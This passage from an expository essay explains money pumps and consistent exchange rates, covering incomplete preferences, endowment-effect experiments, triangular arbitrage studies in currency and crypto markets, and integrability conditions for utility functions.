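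3. Run through all the offers as many times as there are goods. If the last run still lowers a cap, there is a money pump. If it doesn't, the caps themselves are values that fit every offer.

With n goods, n − 1 runs are enough to reach every good by its cheapest route, because a route that visits a good twice gains nothing unless there is a money pump. If a further run still lowers a cap, there is a money pump.

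With blue balls as the numeraire, a blue ball starts with a value of 1. The agent sells a red ball for 15 blue, which caps red's value at 15. The agent sells a green ball for either 60 blue or 3 red, so green's cap is 45, the lower of the two prices. But the agent also buys green balls for 50 blue each, which lowers the cap on a blue ball to 45/50, or 0.9. Each further trip around this loop lowers the caps by another 10%, so they never settle. If the agent pays only 40 blue for a green ball, the caps settle at 15 for red and 45 for green.

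Trades with several goods on one side, such as strawberries for an orange and an apple, don't form loops between pairs of goods. Linear programming, which solves sets of linear inequalities, can search for values or a money pump in that case.

### The tightest rates

The cap of 45 is also the fewest blue balls an outsider can trade to get a green ball from the agent. A direct trade takes 60 blue balls, but the outsider can trade 45 blue for 3 red, then trade the 3 red for a green. In general, the least an outsider can give for a good through any chain of trades equals the highest value of that good that is consistent with the agent's offers.

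No fitting value can be higher than this lowest price, because each trade in the chain limits the value of the next good, and these limits multiply along the chain. The lowest prices themselves do fit. If each good's value is set to its lowest price and the agent still loses on some trade, then the agent is selling a good for something worth less than that good's lowest price. An outsider could buy what the agent accepts at its own lowest price, trade it for the good, and so get the good for less than its lowest price, which is a contradiction.

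The same argument in reverse shows that the most an outsider can get for a good equals the lowest value that fits. Mathematicians use the term duality for this kind of match between the best route and the most extreme values. At the safe price of 40 blue for a green ball, the match gives the following ranges.

| Exchange rate | Agent's own prices | Best prices through any chain | Range of fitting values |
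|---|---|---|---|
| Blue per red | 10 to 15 | 13.33 to 15 | 13.33 to 15 |
| Red per green | 2 to 3 | 2.67 to 3 | 2.67 to 3 |
| Blue per green | 40 to 60 | 40 to 45 | 40 to 45 |

An outsider who wants to sell red balls, for example, gets more by trading them for green balls first than by selling them directly for 10 blue each. Three red balls buy one green ball, which sells for 40 blue, so each red ball brings in 13.33 blue.

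The ranges contain every list of values that fits, but we can't choose from each range independently. A red ball can be worth 13.5 blue and a green one 45, but not both at once, because the agent sells a green ball for 3 red, which would then be worth only 40.5 blue. As the spreads shrink to zero, the ranges narrow to the single list of values from the fruit table. With spreads, the logarithms of the values still give each good a height, but the difference between two goods' heights is now only the least that a trade between them can cost.

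### Agents that keep what they have

An agent can have something like a spread even when goods are indivisible. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, considers an agent that prefers a pizza with pepperoni or mushrooms to a plain one, and a pizza with both toppings to any of the others. Offered a swap between pepperoni and mushroom, it keeps whichever it has. Wentworth distinguishes this from indifference, because an indifferent agent would swap the two back and forth for free.

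This agent's preferences contain no cycles, so no sequence of trades it accepts can bring it back to where it started and leave it worse off. Each pizza can also be given a number so that every swap the agent accepts moves it to a higher number. Pepperoni can have 1 and mushroom 2, or the other way round, as long as plain pizza is below them and pizza with both toppings is above. Wentworth calls such an assignment a weak utility function. As with the range from 10 to 15 blue balls, several assignments fit the accepted trades, but none explains the refusals.

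Wentworth explains the refusals by treating the agent as a committee whose members must all agree to a change. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. Both approve of adding a topping, but the member who would lose their topping vetoes any swap between the two. According to him, such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles. The smallest number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for the pizza agent.

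The cautious agent with the red balls is also a committee of two, one member valuing a red ball at 10 blue and the other at 15. They agree to buy only at 10 or less and to sell only at 15 or more. With green balls at the safe price, it takes three members:

| Member | Red ball in blue | Green ball in blue | Green ball in red |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.33 | 40 | 3 |
| B | 15 | 40 | 2.67 |
| C | 15 | 45 | 3 |

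This committee pays the lowest number in each column and charges the highest, which gives exactly the tightest rates. This works for any list of offers that doesn't allow a money pump. By Farkas's lemma, if no set of values that fits the offers makes a trade a loss for the agent, an outsider could already assemble that trade, or one slightly worse for the agent, from the agent's existing offers. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, similarly describes people who find several utility functions reasonable and may reach no verdict when those functions conflict.

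An agent that never loses by trading in a circle can still turn down free gains. Suppose one person offers the cautious agent 12 blue balls for a red ball, and another offers it a red ball for 11 blue balls. It refuses both trades, although together they would gain it a blue ball. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) therefore withdraws Wentworth's claim that nothing is wrong with the pizza agent's preferences, arguing that such an agent could commit in advance to more complete preferences and do better even by its original ones. A critic objected in a comment on the paper that this argument assumes a short-sighted agent, which vetoes any trade that would leave it worse off according to one of its utility functions, and that agents following other rules would not miss these gains.

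### Mugs, chocolate and cash

People often behave like the pizza agent. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, describe an experiment that Knetsch ran in three classes. Students in the first class received a coffee mug for filling in a short questionnaire and could then swap it for a bar of Swiss chocolate. Students in the second received the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. Students in the third chose between the two. Of the students who started with a mug, 89 per cent kept it, while 10 per cent of those who started with chocolate swapped it for a mug. In the third class, 56 per cent chose the mug. No student faced both swaps, but if the classes were alike, at least 79 per cent of students would have kept whichever item they received.

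The three economists measured the same reluctance in money. In their first experiment, 44 students at Cornell University began by trading tokens, which the experimenters redeemed for an amount of cash that differed from student to student. Students marked on a form whether they would trade at each price, and the experimenters worked out the price at which supply met demand. The students then traded mugs under the same rules. Half of them received a mug that sold for $6 in the campus bookstore, and the other half could buy one with their own money. There were four rounds of trading, and one round, picked at random, was binding.

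Because the mugs went to alternate seats, the people who liked mugs most should have been spread evenly between owners and non-owners, so about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands in each round. There were 33 token trades over three rounds, as predicted, but no more than 4 mugs changed hands in any round. The median owner asked $5.25 throughout, while the median buyer offered $2.75 in the first round and $2.25 afterwards.

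A later experiment with 59 students drew the price at random, which ruled out the possibility that students had misstated their prices to influence the market price. Two more experiments added a group of choosers, who had no mug and chose, at each price, between receiving a mug and receiving the cash.

| Mug experiment | Median seller | Median chooser | Median buyer | Expected trades | Actual trades |
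|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell, fourth round | $5.25 | – | $2.25 | 11 | 2 |
| Random price | $5.75 | – | $2.25 | 14.5 | 6 |
| Choosers added | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 | 12.5 | 3 |
| Choosers added, price tags left on | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 | 19 | 1 |

Sellers and choosers faced the same decision, since each would leave with either a mug or the cash. Yet sellers valued the mug at about twice as much as choosers did, or more, and choosers' valuations were closer to those of buyers. Kahneman and colleagues infer that the gap comes mostly from reluctance to give up the mug, not reluctance to pay, and that people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Economists use the term "endowment effect" for the extra value people put on what they own.

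The buyers and sellers were different people, so the experiments don't measure any one person's spread. But because the experimenters assigned the roles without regard to taste, a typical student would presumably have asked over $5 for a mug and paid little more than $2 for one. An outsider can't exploit this spread, because buying a mug from such a person and selling it back would lose the outsider money. But the spread prevents some trades, even though the person without a mug may like mugs more than the owner does.

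A spread might also come from uncertainty about what a mug is worth. According to Wikipedia's *Endowment effect*, David Gal argues that people have no precise valuation of a mug, so neither buyers nor sellers have much reason to trade within a range of prices. This is close to the committee reading, in which several values apply at once. It explains the choosers less well, unless people with imprecise valuations tend to take the cash when they have neither the mug nor the cash yet.

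In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) suspected that participants had misunderstood the procedure. If so, each person may have a single value for a mug, which a clearer procedure would reveal. They combined the safeguards that earlier experimenters had used separately, including anonymity, practice, and training in a bidding method that rewards people for stating their true values. With these safeguards, they found no gap for mugs.

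Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated the experiment and also found no gap for mugs. They did find one for lottery tickets under the same procedures, and pointed out that Plott and Zeiler's own unpublished lottery data contained one too. Plott and Zeiler (2010) answered in a working paper, *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, that the lotteries had served only as practice for the mugs and that misunderstandings had contaminated the results. They accepted that two sentences of their original abstract might mislead someone who read them alone, because they mentioned lotteries and mugs together and reported no gap. In their published reply, Plott and Zeiler (2011) added that people's beliefs about how a lottery would turn out depended on whether they were buying or selling, in which case buyers and sellers were not pricing the same thing.

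The result for mugs has not always been replicated. *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap* (Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler, 2015) used the same kind of training and practice and still found a gap. Even participants who never made a plainly inferior choice in the practice lotteries, and so seemed to understand the bidding, had a gap for mugs. Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to be its main source.

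## Currency markets: how closely quoted rates meet the condition

Currency dealers quote rates between many pairs of currencies, and nobody sets all of those quotes together. For the major currencies, the rates around a loop still multiply to almost exactly one, because traders can profit whenever the product is too far from one.

### A round trip through three currencies

Suppose dealers quote 1.10 dollars per euro and 150 yen per dollar. A euro should then buy 1.10 × 150 = 165.00 yen. If dealers instead quote 165.30 yen per euro, a trader can sell a euro for 165.30 yen, trade the yen for 165.30/150 = 1.102 dollars, and trade the dollars for 1.102/1.10 = 1.0018 euros. This sequence of trades, called triangular arbitrage, gains about 0.18 per cent, or roughly 1,800 euros on a million.

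Trading costs, such as fees and spreads, can make a small inconsistency in the rates unprofitable to exploit. If each of the three trades costs 0.1 per cent, the trader ends up with 1.0018 × 0.999³ = 0.9988 euros, a loss of about 0.12 per cent. The round trip is profitable only if each trade costs less than about 0.06 per cent.

People who want to change money anyway can profit from smaller inconsistencies, because a detour through a third currency adds only one fee, whereas a round trip incurs three. At a cost of 0.1 per cent per trade, a company that needs dollars gets 1.10 × 0.999 = 1.0989 dollars for a euro by trading directly. Going through yen gets it 1.102 × 0.999² = 1.0998 dollars, or 0.08 per cent more. Economists call this one-way arbitrage, and Cournot had it in mind when he imagined people sending silver through a third city.

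### How trading closes the gap

Each quote covers a limited amount of currency. Once that amount has been traded, the next-best price becomes the quote, so the arbitrageur's own trades move all three rates. Selling euros for yen pushes the euro below 165.30 yen, buying dollars with yen pushes the dollar above 150 yen, and buying euros with dollars pushes the euro above 1.10 dollars. Each change reduces the gain from the next round trip.

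If trading cost nothing and all three rates moved by the same proportion, the gain would disappear at about 165.20 yen per euro, 150.09 yen per dollar and 1.1007 dollars per euro. In practice, the rate with the fewest orders behind it is likely to move furthest. The arbitrageur doesn't need to know which quote was out of line. Aiba, Hatano and colleagues built the effect of arbitrage on rates into a model of the yen, dollar and euro in *Triangular arbitrage as an interaction among foreign exchange rates*, and report that the model explains the actual rates well.

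Quotes can also come back into line without arbitrage, because a dealer may notice a bad quote and withdraw it. In *Free Lunch! Arbitrage Opportunities in the Foreign Exchange Markets*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2012) studied EBS, an electronic currency-trading platform, and found that the trades an arbitrageur would make became more frequent in the second after an opportunity appeared. This suggests that traders take these opportunities, though it doesn't prove that any one trader completed all three trades.

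### Gaps between the major currencies

Early studies found large, lasting gaps. In data from 1999, Aiba and colleagues found arbitrage opportunities among the yen, dollar and euro about 6.4 per cent of the time, or 90 minutes a day, and some lasted up to about 1,000 seconds. However, the study used indicative quotes, which are approximate prices that dealers are not committed to trade at.

In *The Mirage of Triangular Arbitrage in the Spot Foreign Exchange Market*, Fenn, Howison and colleagues (2008) argued that indicative quotes, at which traders cannot necessarily deal, had exaggerated departures from path independence. They used prices at which traders could deal, recorded every second by HSBC. For each second, they multiplied the three rates around a loop, using the buying or selling price a trader would face. The product was typically between 0.9999 and 1, so a round trip usually lost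 no more than 0.01%.

Between 2 and 27 October 2005, the product of the quoted rates around the loop of euro, dollar and Swiss franc rose above one 10,018 times, counting both directions. About 60 per cent of these arbitrage opportunities lasted no more than a second, and 95 per cent no more than five. In 94 per cent of them, the potential gain was less than 0.01 per cent, or 100 dollars on a million-dollar trade. More opportunities appeared in the busiest hours, when spreads were narrow and prices changed rapidly, but they disappeared sooner because more traders were there to take them.

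A trader who sees a gap may still not profit from it. The three orders take a few milliseconds to arrive, and if one price has changed by then, the trader is left holding a currency they didn't want. Fenn and colleagues estimated that getting out of this position typically costs about 0.015 per cent, more than most of the gaps were worth. For loops through the yen, they calculated that a trader would have to complete about 80 per cent of attempts to break even.

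Fenn and colleagues also simulated a trader who staked a million euros on every yen opportunity in those four weeks, making more than 17,000 round trips. If every attempt succeeded, the trader would have made just under 400,000 euros, before about 102,000 euros in fees. If the trader completed all the opportunities that lasted over a second but only 80 per cent of the shorter ones, the profit fell to around 100,000 euros, which the fees would have used up. They thought even that success rate was unrealistic, given how many traders were competing.

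Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2020) found in *Execution Risk and Arbitrage Opportunities in the Foreign Exchange Markets* that the profits another paper's title calls a mirage had been real a few years earlier. They studied firm quotes on EBS from 1999 to 2010 and imagined a trader who sends all three orders as soon as an arbitrage opportunity appears. If a price was the same or better a second later, they assumed the order had gone through. If the price had got worse, they gave the order some chance of having arrived in time. If it had not, they assumed the trader would complete or undo the remaining trades at the new prices.

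Before about 2005, expected profits tended to be positive even after fees and failed orders. Afterward, they were negative unless the trader was fast enough to beat competitors to most trades. Ito and colleagues attribute the change to the banks' computers. EBS began connecting these directly to its system in 2003 and connected them in large numbers from 2005. Fenn and colleagues ran their simulation on data from October 2005, so the two results are compatible.

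The gaps became rarer and shorter-lived. In one week of October 2003, Fenn and colleagues counted 3,590 arbitrage opportunities involving the franc, 41 per cent of which lasted less than a second. In a similar week two years later, they counted 2,672, of which 64 per cent lasted less than a second. Ito and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the chance of an opportunity vanishing within a second rose from under 50 per cent in 1999 to about 90 per cent by 2009.

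Sudden shocks can still cause quoted rates to deviate from the condition. *Detecting correlations and triangular arbitrage opportunities in the Forex* (2019) identifies a large opportunity in 2015, when the Swiss National Bank's intervention disrupted the franc, and a moderate one in 2016, around Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union. It finds no such opportunity in 2018.

### Gaps on cryptocurrency exchanges

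More recent studies look mostly at cryptocurrencies, where trading data are easier to get. Muck, Schmidl and Wolf (2025), in *Wish or reality?*, recorded the best prices for bitcoin, litecoin and a dollar-pegged token on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. They followed one direction around the loop for a week in June 2024.

| | Euro, dollar and franc, HSBC | Dollar token, bitcoin and litecoin, Binance |
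|---|---|---|
| Period | Four weeks, October 2005 | One week, June 2024 |
| Directions around the loop | Both | One |
| Opportunities | 10,018 | 4,879 |
| Lasted a second or less | 60% | 65% |
| Lasted over five seconds | 5% | 16% |
| Size before fees | 94% below 0.01% | 89% below 0.025% |

Arbitrage opportunities appeared in the crypto loop about four times as often, per week and per direction, as they had in the franc loop almost two decades earlier. An ordinary Binance customer paid 0.225 per cent in fees for the three trades, which left only 18 of the 4,879 opportunities profitable. The best prices also applied only to small amounts. A trader who took each of the 18 as soon as it became profitable would have earned $12.43 in the whole week, and would have needed to finish all three trades within 146 milliseconds to avoid losing money on average.

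Customers who traded at least $4 billion a month paid only 0.054 per cent, and 150 opportunities were profitable for them. Even if they had always waited until they could trade the most, they would have earned about $171. In the euro example, the gap of 0.18 per cent would cover this lower fee but not the higher one. Muck and colleagues conclude that the number of opportunities is a poor measure of how inefficient a market is. However, they chose a quiet week and expect more opportunities in a turbulent one.

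These studies count opportunities, but in *A Truckload of Satoshis*, Nemmi, La Morgia and colleagues (2026) tried to count trades that people actually made. They looked for one-way arbitrage, which they had found to be much more common than round trips. Binance and a smaller exchange, Kraken, publish every trade but not who made it, so the researchers searched for purchases of a coin followed by a sale of almost exactly the same amount within a fraction of a second, or up to two seconds on Kraken.

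On Binance, they found about 402 million such pairs between August 2017 and May 2023, or 0.94 per cent of all trading by value. They estimate the total profit after fees at $31.2 million, or less than ten cents per pair. Over time, the typical price gap shrank and traders got faster. In one common kind of sequence, the delay between the two trades fell from mostly 70–80 milliseconds to almost always under 10. Gaps stayed larger on Kraken, where they averaged 0.2 per cent in the last quarter of the data, compared with 0.04 per cent on Binance.

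The profits may be overestimated, because Nemmi and colleagues kept only the range of delays in which the matched pairs made money overall, and could have missed many failed attempts. An earlier version of the study, *Empirical Analysis of Indirect Internal Conversions in Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2020), also measured round trips and found that 95 per cent of them were profitable, with an average net return of 0.093 per cent. This is consistent with the small profits in the 2024 data, because traders can skip unprofitable opportunities.

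### Rules that keep a loop open

Arbitrage works only if traders can make every trade in the loop. Governments sometimes prevent this when they set several official rates for one currency. Suppose a central bank sells dollars for 10 pesos to importers of medicine and for 20 pesos to everyone else. An importer who could resell the cheap dollars would turn 10,000 pesos into 1,000 dollars and then into 20,000 pesos, so the rates around the loop multiply to 2. If the bank rations the cheap dollars and bans their resale, few people can make the round trip. Their trades also don't move the official rates, because the bank sets those by decree, so the gap can last as long as the bank can afford it.

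No single value of the peso fits both exchange rates unless we treat dollars for medicine as a different good from other dollars.

In a prediction market, a missing type of trade can keep traders from profiting from mispriced contracts. Traders buy YES contracts, which pay out if an event has a certain outcome, and NO contracts, which pay out if it doesn't. The prices of all the contracts on one event have to fit together, much like exchange rates. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines a platform whose rules let traders convert contracts in one direction but not in reverse. Traders can use this conversion to profit from mispriced NO contracts, but they would need the reverse conversion to profit from mispriced YES contracts.

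The paper counts 36 episodes of profitable mispricing on the NO side and 2,098 on the YES side. The two counts were similar in an earlier sample, from before the platform offered the conversion tool. This doesn't prove that the tool caused the difference, because the platform also changed how it matched buyers with sellers. But it is what one would expect if prices stay consistent only where somebody can profit from correcting them.

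### Prices without a utility function

If all the quotes are consistent at noon, each currency has one value at that moment, but the values may change a minute later. Someone who buys euros at noon and sells them a minute later may therefore gain or lose, even though the rates multiply to one around every loop at both times. The values also apply only to small amounts, because a large order moves the quotes. They are therefore little help in predicting how the market would trade if its holdings were different, which a utility function would have to describe.

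Wentworth recounts in *Why Not Subagents?* that he started by asking what the utility function of the world's financial markets was. He concluded that a market of traders who each maximise utility can be impossible to exploit even though the market itself maximises no utility function.

A market of two people shows how this can happen. Ann prefers tea and has utility tea³ × sugar, so her marginal rate is 3 × sugar/tea. Ben prefers sugar and has utility tea × sugar³, so his marginal rate is sugar/(3 × tea). The table shows two ways to divide 16 pounds of each good between them.

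| | Ann holds | Ben holds | Sugar per pound of tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is richer | 15 tea, 10 sugar | 1 tea, 6 sugar | 2 |
| Ben is richer | 6 tea, 1 sugar | 10 tea, 15 sugar | 0.5 |

In each row, Ann and Ben have the same marginal rate, so they have no reason to trade with each other. If an outsider offers them a pound of tea for a pound of sugar, Ann accepts when she is richer, but both refuse when Ben is richer. The market holds the same total of each good in both cases, but its exchange rate is four times as high in one as in the other. A utility function over totals would give only one rate for 16 pounds of each, so no such function can describe this market.

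An outsider still can't use a series of trades to take goods from Ann and Ben for nothing. Suppose the trades left the two with less tea in total and no more sugar, although neither ever accepted a trade that made them worse off. Ann and Ben could then have divided their original goods so that each had what they ended up with, plus a share of the leftover tea. Both would have been better off than when they started, which contradicts the assumption that they had no worthwhile trades left to make with each other.

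One reply is that a market might have preferences over allocations (who holds what) rather than totals. The two rows of the table are then different states, and the market's rates can differ between them without inconsistency, just as one person's rate can change with what that person holds.

But traders in a market can still turn down free gains, even if we describe the market in terms of allocations. Suppose an outsider offers to take a pound of tea from Ann and give Ben 2 pounds of sugar. Ann refuses, because she gets nothing. The outsider then offers to give Ann 3 pounds of tea and take 2 pounds of sugar from Ben, and Ben refuses. If they had accepted both offers, Ann would have had 2 more pounds of tea and Ben would have had the same amount of sugar as before, and Ann could have given Ben one of those pounds of tea.

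Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, persuaded Wentworth that capable traders would find a way to collect such gains. *Why Not Subagents?* illustrates this with two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. They could sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both want.

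The essay argues that with enough contracts of this kind, the group comes to act like a single utility maximiser. It acknowledges that the contract may fail if the two people expect different offers. It also notes that most economists deny that a single maximiser can represent most real markets, but argues that if they are right, someone could earn money by arranging the missing contracts.

The currency data don't show whether people collect the gains available through contracts. An arbitrageur can act alone and needs only three orders, whereas a contract requires people to find each other, agree on what offers to expect, and divide the gains. Markets can therefore be very good at eliminating arbitrage while many of the gains from contracts remain uncollected.

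### How markets and agents are corrected

Arbitrageurs who profit from inconsistent quotes also correct them. They buy up what is on offer at the bad price, which moves the price whether or not the dealer understands why. This correction depends on people watching for inconsistencies. *Double Exponential Instability of Triangular Arbitrage Systems* (2012) describes an "arbitrage paradox" in which, if there were never any opportunities, nobody would have a reason to monitor the rates, and opportunities could reappear.

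An agent's own exchange rates don't have to respond in this way. Suppose a trading program always trades at the three inconsistent rates from the euro example, in any amount and without fees. An outsider who takes a million euros around the loop gains about 1,800 euros at the program's expense. The outsider has no reason to point out the mistake and, because the rates stay the same, can repeat the loop until the program runs out of money.

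The program's rates change only if it learns from its losses or someone replaces it. *Why Not Subagents?* mentions other ways an agent's preferences might become more coherent, such as a designer or a training process adjusting them before the agent trades. All of these require the losses to affect whoever or whatever sets the rates. If nobody offers the agent the losing series of trades, or the losses are too small for anyone to notice, its rates can stay inconsistent indefinitely.

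## Exchange rates that change with what one holds

When an agent's price for tea depends on how much tea, sugar and money it already has, one utility function may still account for its marginal rates at every bundle. We can test this by adding up what the agent pays over a series of small trades and checking whether the total depends on their order.

### Prices that do not depend on money

Suppose an agent holds x pounds of tea and y pounds of sugar, and trades both for coins. Let p(x) be its price for tea and p(y) its price for sugar, both in coins per pound:

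- p(x) = 10 − 2x − y
- p(y) = 8 − x − 2y

The agent buys and sells very small amounts at these prices, which change as its holdings change. It starts with neither good and ends with a pound of each.

- If it buys the tea first, its price for tea falls steadily from 10 to 8, so the pound costs 9 coins. Its price for sugar then falls from 7 to 5, so the sugar costs 6. The total is 15.
- If it buys the sugar first, its price for sugar falls from 8 to 6, so the sugar costs 7. Its price for tea then falls from 9 to 7, so the tea costs 8. The total is again 15.

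To find the utility function, we can use the tea-first route to every bundle. The tea costs 10x − x², and the sugar then costs (8 − x)y − y². The sum is

U = 10x + 8y − x² − y² − xy.

The slope of U as tea increases is p(x), and its slope as sugar increases is p(y), so U is a potential for the two prices. U is 15 when the agent holds a pound of each, whatever route it took to get there. The agent's full utility is U plus its coins, because every purchase at the agent's own prices raises U by the number of coins it pays.

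If the price of sugar is instead p(y) = 8 − 2y, it no longer depends on tea. The tea-first route then costs 9 + 7 = 16 coins, while the sugar-first route still costs 7 + 8 = 15. An outsider can therefore sell the agent tea and then sugar for 16 coins, buy back the tea for 8, and buy back the sugar for 7. Each round trip leaves the agent with the same goods and one coin fewer. If the outsider trades in the opposite direction, the agent gains a coin each time.

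### The cross-derivative test

We can detect this loss from the prices alone by checking whether two cross-derivatives are equal at every bundle. The first, ∂p(x)/∂y, is the change in the price of tea per extra pound of sugar, with everything else fixed. The second, ∂p(y)/∂x, is the change in the price of sugar per extra pound of tea. At the original prices, both are −1. At the altered prices, the first is still −1 but the second is 0.

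In *Exterior Differential Calculus and Aggregation Theory*, Chiappori and Ekeland (1996) explain the test by comparing two routes around a tiny rectangle. An agent who buys a small amount h of tea and a small amount k of sugar can buy either one first. The order matters because the first purchase changes the exchange rate for the second good.

- Buying tea first changes the sugar bill by h × k × ∂p(y)/∂x.
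- Buying sugar first changes the tea bill by h × k × ∂p(x)/∂y.

The rest of the bill is the same in either order, so buying tea first costs more by the area of the rectangle, h × k, multiplied by the gap ∂p(y)/∂x − ∂p(x)/∂y. At the altered prices, the gap is 0 − (−1) = 1 everywhere, so for a rectangle one pound by one pound, buying tea first costs the agent 1 coin more.

A larger loop can be divided into many small rectangles. Where two rectangles share a side, the payments along it cancel because their loops run along it in opposite directions. The loss around the large loop is therefore the sum of the gaps over the area inside it, which is Green's theorem. The agent that priced tea at 5 coins plus 5 per pound of sugar, and sugar at 5 coins plus 10 per pound of tea, has a gap of 10 − 5 = 5, which matches the 5 coins it lost on a one-pound square.

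The loss is easy to miss in small trials because it depends on the area of the loop. At fixed rates, making the trades a tenth as large reduces the loss to a tenth. Here, a loop of a tenth of a pound by a tenth of a pound loses only a hundredth of a coin. A tester who rounds to whole coins would see no loss, but an outsider making larger trades could still take a coin per round.

If the cross-derivatives match at every bundle, each rectangle contributes zero, so the total around any loop that we can fill with rectangles is also zero. With more than two goods, the cross-derivatives must match for every pair. *Vilfredo Pareto and the Integrability Problem of Demand Functions* (Suda, 2007) lists three equivalent statements: the rates are the slopes of one function, their cross-derivatives match, and the total along a path depends only on its endpoints.

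With n goods besides money, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs of goods, which is also the number of independent triangles in a table of fixed rates for n goods and money. But each condition now has to hold at every bundle.

### When the prices depend on money too

An agent with more coins may pay more for tea. Buying sugar then changes what the agent will pay for tea in two ways, because it leaves the agent with more sugar and fewer coins.

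To find the right condition, suppose a utility function exists, and start from one bundle. Let M(x, y) be the number of coins that, together with x pounds of tea and y pounds of sugar, would leave the agent as well off as the starting bundle. The graph of M is an indifference surface. M falls at the rate p(x) as tea increases and at the rate p(y) as sugar increases.

For any smooth function, the slope in one direction changes with movement in the other by the same amount whichever direction comes first. So p(x) must change along the surface per pound of sugar exactly as p(y) changes per pound of tea. An extra pound of sugar changes p(x) directly by ∂p(x)/∂y. It also costs p(y) coins, which changes p(x) by a further −p(y)·∂p(x)/∂m, where m is the agent's money. The same reasoning applies to p(y), so the condition is

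∂p(x)/∂y − p(y)·∂p(x)/∂m = ∂p(y)/∂x − p(x)·∂p(y)/∂m.

Economists call this the integrability condition. The left side is the change in the price of tea when the agent buys and pays for a little sugar. The right side is the change in the price of sugar when it buys and pays for a little tea. A tester can measure each side by asking the agent for its price for one good before and after it buys a little of the other, without estimating the effect of money separately. If money has no effect on prices, the condition reduces to the cross-derivative test.

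Testing prices at a fixed amount of money can wrongly pass or wrongly fail them. Suppose an agent prices a pound of tea at a tenth of its money and a pound of sugar always at 10 coins. Neither price depends directly on the amount of the other good, so the prices pass the test. But buying a pound of sugar costs 10 coins, which lowers the price of tea by 1 coin, while buying tea doesn't affect the price of sugar.

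An outsider can exploit this. The agent starts with 100 coins and buys a pound of tea in small amounts, which leaves it with 90.48. It then buys a pound of sugar for 10, which leaves 80.48. Selling the tea brings it to only 88.95, because it now has less money and so accepts less than it paid. It sells the sugar for 10 and ends with 98.95 coins, a loss of 1.05. If it also priced sugar at a tenth of its money, it would lose nothing.

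The opposite error occurs with an agent whose utility is coins × tea + sugar. When it holds m coins and x pounds of tea, its price is m/x for tea and 1/x for sugar. At fixed money, tea affects the price of sugar but sugar doesn't affect the price of tea, so the agent fails the simple test even though it has a utility function. Suppose it starts with 12 coins and a pound of tea. If it buys a second pound of tea and then a pound of sugar, it pays 6 coins for the tea and 0.5 for the sugar. If it buys the sugar first, it pays 1 coin for the sugar and 5.5 for the tea, so the total is 6.5 coins in either order.

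The derivation shows that the condition is necessary. If the rates change smoothly, the condition is also sufficient for such surfaces to exist around each bundle. This follows from Frobenius's theorem, which Border (2003) applies to consumers in *The “Integrability Problem”*.

### The integrating factor

Suppose an automated exchange holds a pool of m coins, x pounds of tea and y pounds of sugar, and accepts any trade that leaves the product m·x·y unchanged. In a very small trade of tea for coins, its tea increases by the same percentage as its coins decrease. Its marginal rate is therefore m/x for tea and, similarly, m/y for sugar. These rates satisfy the integrability condition, since both sides equal −m/(xy).

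Say the pool starts with 1,000 coins and 10 pounds of each good. A trader who takes 2 pounds of tea must bring the coins up to 100,000/(8 × 10) = 1,250, so the tea costs 250. If the trader then takes 2 pounds of sugar, the coins must rise to 1,562.50, so the sugar costs 312.50. In the opposite order, the sugar costs 250 and the tea 312.50, so the total is the same.

Even so, the rates aren't the slopes of any function of tea, sugar and coins. Such a function would have slopes m/x for tea, m/y for sugar and 1 for coins, since a coin is always worth one coin. Its cross-derivatives for tea and coins would have to be equal, but an extra coin raises the price of tea by 1/x, while extra tea leaves the price of a coin at 1.

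The mismatch appears when the pool receives tea or coins and gives nothing in return. Suppose the owner doubles the pool's tea from 10 pounds to 20 and its coins from 1,000 to 2,000, valuing each small addition at the pool's current rates.

| Order of gifts | Tea, in coins | Coins | Total | Total after dividing each addition by m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, then coins | 693 | 1,000 | 1,693 | 1.386 |
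| Coins, then tea | 1,386 | 1,000 | 2,386 | 1.386 |

The same gifts have different values in coins because doubling the pool's coins doubles its price for tea. Dividing the slopes by m removes the discrepancy. They become 1/x for tea, 1/y for sugar and 1/m for coins, which are the slopes of ln x + ln y + ln m = ln(mxy).

The multiplier 1/m is an integrating factor, a positive number at each bundle by which marginal rates are multiplied to give the slopes of a utility function. Since a marginal rate is a ratio of marginal utilities, multiplying the price of tea by the marginal utility of a coin gives the marginal utility of tea. The integrability condition guarantees that such a multiplier exists, at least near each bundle.

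A field that fails the cross-derivative test has some circulation, or curl. With three goods, Chiappori and Ekeland's version of the condition allows curl as long as its axis is at right angles to the arrow at each point. There are then still surfaces that cross all the arrows at right angles, as Fisher required. Only the arrows' lengths are wrong, and the integrating factor corrects them.

Many factors work equally well. Multiplying the pool's rates by xy instead gives my, mx and xy, which are the slopes of mxy. This function gives different numbers from ln(mxy) but ranks all bundles in the same order, so both fit the same trades. *Revisiting the problem of integrability in utility theory* (Hadjisavvas and Penot, 2015) also starts from the fact that observed behaviour can't determine a unique utility function.

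Suda associates the strict test with cardinal utility, which measures how much better one bundle is than another, and the weaker condition with ordinal utility, which only ranks them. A utility function derived from rates that depend on money therefore only ranks bundles. The differences in utility between bundles depend on the choice of factor, and the trades provide no basis for choosing one.

### Heat, temperature and entropy

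A force that comes from potential energy needs no such correction, because adding up the force along a path gives the change in energy directly. This case corresponds to an agent whose money doesn't affect its prices. Entropy is the closer physical counterpart for the pool.

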